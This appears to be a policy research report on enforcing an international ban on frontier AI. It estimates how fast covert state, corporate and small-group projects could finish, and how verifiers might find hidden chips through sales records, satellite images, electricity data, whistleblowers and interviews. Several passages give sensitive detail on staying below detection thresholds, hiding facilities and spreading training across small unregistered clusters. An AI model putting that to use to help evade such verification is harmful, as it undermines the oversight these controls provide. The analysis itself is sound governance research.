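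Scher adds that people in the industry see many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Suppose a project has ten promising ideas, only one of which will work at large scale, and needs 10^24 FLOP to test each. It could test all ten in a month with 10,000 H100s, but would need 50 years with 16, so it would have to guess which idea works.

Scher notes that published analyses disagree about how far computation limits research overall, and that the public evidence doesn't settle the question. If a laboratory gained a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, progress might speed up many times over, provided the extra researchers could work out better experiments by reasoning. But if every real advance needs a large experiment, most of them would be waiting for time on the cluster. The answer matters most for a covert state project, which would probably find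 it easier to recruit staff than to obtain chips.

### How fast the requirement falls

A violator also benefits from other people's research. Barnett's 2026 paper gives estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the computation a capability requires falls by a factor of *g* every year, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/ln(*g*) years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Once the requirement has fallen to 10^24 FLOP, 16 H100s can meet it by running for five years.

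| Yearly improvement | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | The same at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 42 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 26 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 17 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 11 |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that it helps small runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' work is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since a method whose benefit grows with scale does less for someone with few chips. The highest rates probably also overstate a violator's gains, because a developer trying to match an existing model can train on that model's output, which takes fewer resources than developing a new capability first. A violator trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such model to copy. A rate of 3 to 16 seems a reasonable working range for a capability that nobody has reached.

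When methods improve threefold a year, a project facing a training run longer than about eleven months will finish sooner if it waits for better methods before starting. A group with 16 H100s that needed 10^24 FLOP would do best to wait about a year and a half and then train for eleven months, finishing in about two and a half years instead of five. If a ban stopped progress, the group would have to do the full five-year run.

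The last column of the table shows what might happen if a ban slowed research to a tenth of its former rate. The tenth applies to the logarithm of the improvement, so a threefold yearly gain becomes a gain of about 12 per cent. This matches the upper end of Scher's informal guess that a ban would leave 1 to 10 per cent of research effort, but only if progress is proportional to effort. It may not be, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might reduce progress by much less than nine-tenths. If progress followed the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would produce about a third of the progress, and the hundredfold fall would take 13 years instead of 42.

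Either figure is a large improvement on four years. For violators with few chips, the rate at which methods improve affects *T* more than any other input. This is the best quantitative argument for including research in a ban. But an average rate can't account for sudden discoveries, which worry Scher and colleagues more.

### Experts, and AI systems that can replace them

Few people have the skills to train a frontier model. Much of what they know, such as how to tell early that a large run is going wrong, isn't in published papers. A government can assign experts to a secret programme, although Barnett thinks it would struggle to recruit top researchers without anybody noticing. An established developer already employs experts. A small group has to persuade a few to risk prison, and without them it would waste scarce chips on mistakes that an experienced team would avoid.

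AI systems could remove much of this obstacle. A system that does research reads the literature, proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. A violator with such a system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Scher said in June 2026 that people were still important to research at frontier companies, but he expects AI systems to do much of it by the time a ban begins.

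The timing of the ban therefore matters a great deal, because the draft agreement leaves existing models in use. A violator still has to find experts if those models can only assist them, but could replace experts with these legally available models if they can do most of the research alone.

Replacing people with AI models takes chips, though, because each copy of a model needs some and the experiments need others. A group with 16 H100s might use its entire cluster to run one large model and have nothing left to test the model's ideas. A state with 500,000 could use half to run AI researchers and half for experiments. Automated research would therefore most help projects with many chips but few people. Scher points out that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. If those became good researchers, small groups would benefit too.

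Barnett is more worried. He argues that a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress just by running, without any large training run, and he considers such a model catastrophically dangerous in itself. His conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, and it depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. If it can, a violator with the right model might need little else. If large experiments remain necessary, the violator would still face the chip shortage, though the model could give excellent advice on how to deal with it.

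### What an existing model gives a violator

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. For the largest open models of 2026, the weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a model of that size.

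A group with 16 H100s would need about 50 years to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the model's developer has released the weights, the group can download them within a day or so and use all its computation for further training. In six months it could add 10^23 FLOP, the draft agreement's whole allowance for post-training. It would have to work on a smaller model or change only part of a large one, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

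Starting from an existing model doesn't by itself make superintelligence achievable. The group would still have to add whatever the model lacks, and developers with thousands of times as many chips have been trying to do that for years. How much the group gains depends on how capable the model already is. A released model that could do AI research unaided would help a violator much more than one that could only write competent code.

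A stolen model could give a violator more than a released one, because companies don't publish everything they train. Thieves might also take the training code and the records of past experiments, which would spare a project many failed runs. Theft would be especially useful to a state, which has intelligence services to carry it out and enough chips to use what they steal.

Neither kind of leak can be undone. Barnett points out that once others know a model exists, a government may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. He therefore wants restrictions to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous or could be modified into one that is. A later ban would have to control the small clusters that can run such a model, which far outnumber the places that can train one.

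### The covert project in *AI 2040*

Estimates of *T* for a whole project are rare. One of the more detailed is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to declare their AI chips, move them into data centres that both countries can audit, and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. *AI 2040: Plan A* then considers what would happen if China cheated.

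If China begins to divert chips a year before the agreement, one estimate is that it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with 80 per cent confidence. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the project has about a two-hundredth of the research capacity available to everyone else.

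Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, summarises the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says the two governments locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and to gain a decisive advantage from it. His 1.5 per cent is near the top of Plan A's range, while 500,000 chips would be only 0.25 per cent of the world total.

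The authors expect such a long delay mainly because computation drives progress and the project has little of it compared with its legal rivals. The project still has a lot in absolute terms. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for about sixty runs of 10^26 FLOP. A delay of more than a decade therefore implies that a decisive system requires much more computation than any current model, much better methods, or both.

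A rough calculation shows how sensitive the estimate is to its assumptions. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^30 FLOP to train with today's methods, a figure chosen only for illustration. The project could finish that training in a year if its methods became about 160 times more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, reaching that point would take 4.6 years. If the project could manage only a third of that rate on its own, again in logarithms, it would take 14 years, and at a tenth of the rate, 46 years. But if 10^28 FLOP were enough with today's methods, the project could skip the research and finish training in 19 months. "More than a decade" is therefore a plausible estimate, but it falls in the middle of a very wide range.

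The authors disagreed with one another about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe themselves as substantially uncertain and want further research. They don't know how much legal research would leak to a hidden project. They also think covert projects would be much more worrying if an agreement started after AI systems had automated most programming. The scenario gives a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough, according to a passage that a reader quotes in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. This estimate can't be turned into a completion time because it combines secrecy with speed.

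The estimate also needs adjusting before it can apply to a ban. In *Plan A*, legal developers keep advancing, and a covert project has to move fast enough to beat them. Under a ban they would stop advancing, so a covert project that took 15 years could still be the first to build a superintelligence. But the project would also progress more slowly under a ban on research, because it would have to make most of its discoveries alone. *Plan A* recommends that AI research be open to everyone, which would let a covert project use whatever others published.

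In the discussion that followed the scenario's release by the AI Futures Project, one commenter challenged its emphasis on chips, arguing that researchers would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because, by his figure, about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the second view for past innovations, but a new kind of algorithm might not follow the same pattern. People often cite the human brain as evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but that doesn't show how soon anyone could achieve it.

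Someone who had worked on the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on chips, with research still legal, would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. If methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, they would be about 14 million times more efficient after 15 years. The guess is therefore reasonable only if the chip shortage slowed research considerably or if superintelligence is very far off. Barnett's catalogue makes such a slowdown less likely for the half of innovations that needed the least compute, but the growing amount of compute used for recent innovations makes it more likely.

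### Completion times for each kind of violator

The ranges below are judgements that combine the arithmetic with the evidence above. They run from the day a project starts. They assume that nobody stops the project and that a dangerous system would take between about 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP with the methods available when the ban began. If the true requirement were outside those limits, all the ranges would shift.

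| Violator | Assumed resources | Completion time *T* |
|---|---|---|
| State working openly outside the ban | 1 million or more H100-equivalents, existing models and staff | 1 to 10 years |
| Covert state project | 100,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents, some experts, perhaps stolen models | 3 to 20 years |
| Established developer | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, expert staff, its own models | 2 to 15 years |
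| Academics or a small group | 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, published methods, open models | Could not finish at first |

A state that works openly would need the least time because it doesn't have to hide its chips or limit whom it hires. According to Epoch AI, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That much computing power could complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in about five months. Members of the agreement would refuse to sell such a state new chips, so it might have to rely on the chips it already had and any it could make.

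The low estimate for a covert state project assumes that the project takes a year to assemble chips, needs about 10^28 FLOP and has models that can already do most of the research. The high estimate assumes fewer chips and slow progress in isolation. It is longer than the decade or so in *AI 2040* because a ban would leave less published research to copy. An assessor who needs a single value could use 8 years for a ban that began before AI systems could do research unaided, and 4 years for one that began afterwards.

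An established developer would start closest to the goal. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 290 days, which in the lowest estimate leaves time for a year of research, but only if it could keep using a large cluster for banned work. Under the draft agreement, its chips would be in monitored facilities, and a developer that lost access to them would be little better off than a small group with unusually good staff.

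Small groups could not finish a banned project in the early years unless they found a new approach to AI or started from a released model that was already close to dangerous. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which is 1/5,000 of the compute needed if the project requires 10^27 FLOP. If better methods cut the required compute threefold each year, they would close that gap in about 8 years. At a tenth of that rate, they would take 78 years. With 1,000 H100s, the gap would close in 4 or 40 years. Until it closes, such groups don't count towards the attempt rate *a*.

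The same applies to individuals with home computers, to sects such as Aum Shinrikyo, and to the many states that have neither large clusters nor experienced researchers. A state could change this by buying chips and hiring experts, if they were available. Individuals and sects would have to wait for someone else's discovery, so an assessor should review their status whenever a much more efficient method or a much more capable open model appears.

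## Finding hidden computing facilities

A covert project with a realistic chance of finishing needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and must power and cool them for years. The finding rate *f* therefore depends partly on whether a verifier can locate undeclared chips. The verifier could be an international inspectorate, a government agency or a rival state's intelligence service.

### Three ways to lose control of chips

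Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement. Control can fail in three ways: someone may use a monitored chip for banned work, a newly made chip may go to an unmonitored site, or inspectors may never find a chip that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by the failure each addresses and found that misuse of monitored chips had received the most attention. They then asked how small a facility could be before each group of measures stopped working.

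Monitored chips pose the least trouble. Inspectors can enter the building, install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power. These measures work for a hundred chips as well as for a hundred thousand, although watching many small facilities costs more than watching a few big ones.

New chips are also fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could register each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored facility. Thefts along the way would matter more if a few hundred chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap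 and Barten see no particular size at which tracking stops working. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. If one became feasible, it would still be larger and easier to detect than the computing site it supplied.

Chips that people already own are hard to find because no one was tracking them when they left the factory. As better methods reduce the computation needed for a dangerous system, a verifier has to look for smaller sites, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings and have fewer workers who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, while control of monitored and new chips still works.

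If tracking new chips works, the verifier has to complete this search only once, at the start of the agreement. But a state that hid chips beforehand would keep any that the search missed. The confidence about monitored and new chips also depends on drastic last resorts, such as shutting down whole facilities or halting chip production, which governments might be unwilling to use.

### What sales records can account for

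The search can begin with estimates of how many AI chips exist and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimates to work out how many are unaccounted for. Epoch attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5 per cent of the total, compared with the 1.5 per cent that the two governments fail to account for in *AI 2040*. They treat the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

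This bound is weaker than it looks, because nobody traced individual chips. Epoch AI estimated the ownership figures from financial data, according to its *Methodology*. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers. Epoch's analysts divided that share among the customers using outside estimates, then checked the results against each company's capital spending. This method can show that Microsoft owns a great many chips, but it would not reveal that 50,000 of them had gone missing.

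A verifier can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and it excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total. If a government took chips from one of its own companies for a covert project, Epoch's count of chips without a known owner would not change. The bound of a million therefore applies to a buyer who acquired chips anonymously, and much less to the United States or China. To catch a state that diverted domestic chips, inspectors would have to compare serial numbers in the manufacturers' records with the chips at each site.

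The number also reflects the stock at one moment, and the stock is growing. *AI 2040* assumes 200 million H100-equivalents for 2029, and five per cent of that would be 10 million. Sales records are still useful for choosing where to look. Epoch AI maintains a database of chip sales and another of imports, which draws on customs data. A verifier could use them to spot a country that declared far fewer chips than it had bought, but would miss a shortfall smaller than the error in the estimates.

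### What satellite images reveal at each size

AI chips give off a lot of heat, and most large data centres remove it with equipment outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how the evidence weakens as a facility gets smaller.

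| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Usual cooling equipment | What an observer could tell from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable, because such equipment is rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Resembles a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive exterior |

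A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs an unusual amount of cooling for a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A group of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore worth investigating. Smaller facilities are harder to identify by their cooling. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, and central chillers serve 19 per cent of American commercial floor space. One with 100 H100-equivalents uses the kind of cooling units found on 43 per cent of the country's commercial buildings.

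The claim that satellite images can reveal data centres down to 10 MW comes from one test, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which used a program designed to identify data centres in such images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This fits the explanation about cooling, but four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

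A nationwide search must also avoid false alarms. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings, five of which contain hidden AI facilities. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors would have to check about 1,000 false leads along with at most five real ones, which would be laborious but possible. If it wrongly flagged one in twenty, they would have about 50,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, then confirming suspected sites with other methods.

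### How much an open search has found

Epoch AI's mapping project gives some idea of how much a search can find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the project in November 2025 with 13 American sites. These housed about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this early figure, but coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December it had reached 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists 99 sites.

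This is fast progress for a non-profit that works mostly from public sources. A government with its own satellites and legal powers should do better. However, the owners weren't hiding these sites. Epoch often learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report or a social media post, and then studies it using satellite images and permits. Its coverage is therefore weak evidence of how many sites it would find if their owners had kept quiet.

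Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and hasn't tried to find every data centre, so the uncovered half isn't a measure of failure either. Its staff warn that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. They have also found that Amazon's standard data centre is an exception to the rule about cooling, as it has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each building, but for now a 10 MW data centre won't necessarily be visible.

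Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for discovering one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images taken that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so analysts would have a long time to notice a state building a new site for a covert project.

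Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a running data centre only roughly. Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus in Memphis ranged from 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW. Images cannot replace a count by inspectors, but they are precise enough to recognise a big site. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is the low end of what a covert state project might have. Foreign analysts can therefore assess a Chinese site of that size when nobody conceals it.

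### What electricity records reveal

An AI data centre draws a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power after hours. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the load is large enough for an electricity company to notice, but many legal customers have similar loads. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. A verifier can therefore use electricity records to list places to check, but not to establish that any of them contains AI chips.

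The list would be useless for finding a facility with 100 H100-equivalents, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of comparable size. The verifier also needs the electricity company to cooperate. A government could order companies on its territory to do so, but a state running a covert project would be very unlikely to let foreigners read its meters.

As chips become more efficient, every detection method that relies on heat or electricity becomes less useful. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At the efficiency of the largest data centre in Epoch's database, 10 MW powers about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Five more years of improvement at that rate would raise this to about 120,000. A site barely large enough to detect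 could then hold enough computing capacity for a covert state project. An agreement that kept new chips out of unmonitored hands would stop this growth, because violators would have only the chips they already had. The longer governments wait to adopt a ban, the more efficient those chips will be.

### How concealment changes the estimates

All these figures are for facilities whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner could weaken all the physical signals. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A state can hide a facility more easily than a private group can, because it can close its airspace to foreign aircraft and control what its officials disclose.

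A verifier can partly compensate for the weaknesses of each method by combining methods that fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If satellite images gave a 30 per cent chance of finding a site and electricity records gave an independent 30 per cent chance, using both would give a 51 per cent chance. The benefit is smaller when the same precautions defeat both methods. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

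Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain and under-investigated. They acknowledge that the breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites. Other limitations make their analysis too favourable to the verifier. They did not assess legal, commercial or diplomatic obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also left out consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous and harder to track than data-centre chips. Their analysis ends when someone detects a violation, so it cannot be used to estimate the stopping probability *s*.

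### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could spread its chips across many sites. The draft agreement of November 2025 does not require owners to register clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a violator who assembles thousands of clusters below this limit and trains a single model across them over the internet. Each site would process a different part of the training data and share its results with the others.

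The draft already forbids this, because it treats chips that work together on one task as a single cluster. But the rule is hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one of the sites would see a small, apparently legal group of chips. The drafters had hoped that ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre, would make such training impractical. MIRI's researcher tested this by reviewing published experiments and building a simulator that extrapolates from them to networks larger than anyone has tried.

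MIRI then tightened the definition of a cluster. An owner would now have to register any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their combined speed is below the old limit. An unregistered site could therefore hold fewer chips. By the simulator's estimate, a violator training a frontier-scale model would need five times as many sites and almost twice as much money. The larger number of sites is the more useful effect, because nearly doubling the cost may not deter a state.

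MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Having so many sites makes it more likely that at least one will be discovered, just as having thousands of researchers makes a rare violation more likely. If each of 10,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery in a year, the chance that someone would find at least one is about 63 per cent. With 100 such sites, it would be 1 per cent. These figures assume that the sites' chances of discovery are independent, but one careful organisation may protect all its sites equally well. Finding one site also doesn't necessarily expose the rest.

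MIRI concludes that a violator is highly unlikely to keep a network of this kind secret, given the initial count of chips, inspections at short notice and the number of people who would know. The conclusion is reasonable if the network needs tens of thousands of sites. But if better methods cut the computation needed a hundredfold, a few hundred sites might be enough, which would remove most of the protection that comes from a violator needing so many. A hundredfold cut would take a little over four years if methods improved threefold each year. MIRI published the post as a summary of a report that had not yet come out, so readers could not check the simulator, and the estimates of cost and numbers are best treated as provisional.

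### Where a more hopeful assessment agrees

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They find that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, and that a full version of each could be enough by itself. One layer is security features built into chips, which could record what each chip does. Two more use devices attached to the chips: network taps that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

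The hardware-based layers are mostly still proposals, and many of the devices have not been built or tested. Baker and colleagues say that violators could probably get around these layers until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Their findings come from existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Encouragingly, they outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but nobody has yet tested those answers against a determined adversary.

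Baker and colleagues treat hidden sites separately in their framework. A verifier must establish that known data centres account for all their use, and also that nobody has secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Taps and sensors can't do much about secret sites, because inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can attach anything to it. Features built into chips could help if every chip had them, but many existing chips would need replacing. To find chips hidden before an agreement, a verifier would have to depend mainly on insiders and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of both as unclear.

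Much of the apparent disagreement with Koopmanschap and Barten therefore arises because the two groups ask different questions. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and make none about a cluster of a hundred. Both groups consider known chips much easier to control than hidden ones, and both want several independent methods rather than satellites alone. Baker and colleagues class satellites among the less robust supplements. The groups do disagree about a hidden site with a few thousand chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect physical searches to do poorly at that size, while Baker and colleagues hope that the other methods would make up for it.

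### Finding rates for large, medium and small projects

If discovery is equally likely at any time, the chance that a verifier finds a project within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*f* × *t*). The ranges below are for a project that tries to hide, and they cover discovery through chip records, satellite images and electricity use, but not through informants. The last column uses eight years, the central completion time suggested earlier for a covert state project under an early ban.

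| Project | Finding rate *f* by this route, per year | Chance of discovery within eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Large: 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, at one site or a few | 0.1 to 0.5 | 55 to 98 per cent |
| Medium: about 10,000 at one site | 0.03 to 0.2 | 21 to 80 per cent |
| Small: 1,000 or fewer | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 15 per cent |

These rates are judgements, since no one has measured them. The figure for a large project has the best support. Epoch's work suggests that a verifier would usually find an unhidden site of this size within a year, and inspectors who check individual serial numbers should notice a shortage of 100,000 chips. Any estimate of how far concealment would lower the rate is a guess, because no state is known to have tried to hide an AI facility on that scale. The risk of discovery would be highest in the first year or two, when owners have to declare their chips and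 inspectors compare the declarations with sales records, and would fall after that.

The range for a medium project depends heavily on Clymer's small sample, and 10,000 H100-equivalents is right at the size where his classifier began to succeed. With a slightly more efficient generation of chips, a project of this size would draw less than 10 MW. An assessor who expects a ban to begin several years from now should use the lower half of the range.

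The table doesn't apply to a large project that spreads its chips over thousands of sites. Physical searches would rarely identify any one of those sites, so its finding rate would depend mostly on how many people knew about the project.

For a small project, the main evidence is that the known physical methods don't work. The upper value of 0.02 allows for luck, such as an inspector who visits for another reason, and for intelligence methods that governments haven't disclosed. An assessor without access to classified information can't tell whether that allowance is too large or too small.

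## Finding banned research through people and records

A building with 100 AI chips looks ordinary from outside, but the people who work there know what research they are doing, and they leave behind code, notes and messages. If a project is too small to detect with satellites or electricity records, a verifier has little evidence other than what these people say and the records they leave.

### Why research is harder to verify than training

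A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors who control the chips can see it. Early experiments need far fewer chips, and those in Barnett's catalogue often need no more than 8 H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Apart from chips and data centres, AI research has little physical presence. A new training method may fit on a page of notes, and its inventor can take it anywhere.

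Rules on research are also harder to apply than rules on training runs. The threshold for a training run is a number, 10^24 FLOP, but an inspector reading a researcher's code has to judge whether the method would significantly advance general-purpose AI.

The verifier's main advantage is that few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A verifier could plausibly keep track of the 5,000, but not of the millions, any of whom might come up with a new approach to AI that needs only ordinary hardware.

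### Scher's catalogue of 28 measures

Scher's June 2026 paper groups 28 possible measures by target and ranks the measures within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits.

| Target | Measures, in Scher's order of priority |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence gathering on known suspects; intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
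| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; compliance statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests of AI models for unexplained gains; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of what people use AI models for; review of training data; monitoring for banned experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
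| Spread of models and methods (3) | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research; preventing their spread; securing unpublished algorithms and data |

Five of these measures would prevent violations rather than detect them: the last three, the orders from leaders, and the education of researchers. Scher drew the list from precedents and related fields, not from trials, and some of the precedents are discouraging. For example, the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

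Even a fairly accurate test would have the same problem with false alarms as a satellite search. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 10,000 researchers, investigators would have about 1,000 innocent suspects.

### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of detecting covert projects. Under Article X of the draft agreement of November 2025, anyone with credible information about a violation could report it to the Technical Body or a member government, anonymously if they wished. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. Members would have to prevent retaliation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and arrange safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect informants from their own governments.

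Scher would also offer whistleblowers money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information helps it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people revealed that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The firm settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

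This model suits companies better than states. A government running a covert project is unlikely to pay a fine that could fund the reward, so the other members would have to fund it. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option but warn that it may look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

Established developers are the violators most exposed to whistleblowing, because many employees would know about a breach and could report it to authorities at home. A secret state laboratory might also have hundreds of potential informants, but they would take much greater risks by reporting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a whistleblower programme could be ready in under a year, but it also calls for reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, which would be hard to achieve.

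Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state or employer might block staff from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular face-to-face meetings, so that an informant doesn't have to make the first approach. But verifiers can only arrange these meetings at sites they already know about. Whistleblowing works least well against a small group whose members all believe in their work.

### Intelligence gathering and interviews

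Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies can investigate a state without its cooperation. Scher's examples of evidence on known suspects include intercepted communications and financial records that show someone hiring researchers or renting chips. To find unknown projects, agencies would first work out who has the skills and resources to do the banned research, then look for signs that any of them had resumed it. They could also read what researchers publish, since someone who breaks the ban out of conviction may post the results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already searches the scientific literature in this way.

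Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 authorised each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. The draft AI agreement borrows this language. It also requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Baker and colleagues expect states with weak intelligence services to rely on states with stronger ones. Here, those would be the United States and China, the two countries best placed to cheat.

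Scher and colleagues think that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips. However, intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet biological programme tenfold, which is a reason for caution. Scher and colleagues doubt that agencies would notice a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

Verifiers could find out what researchers are doing more directly by interviewing people with relevant skills and asking whether they had done banned research since the ban began. Interviewing each of the 5,000 technical staff once a year would take about 20 interviews every working day, which is practical. Covering everyone who attends the main conferences would take about 280 a day. If employment records showed several leading researchers leaving their jobs for no visible reason, that would justify a closer look.

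The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting commercial and military secrets by limiting the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand.

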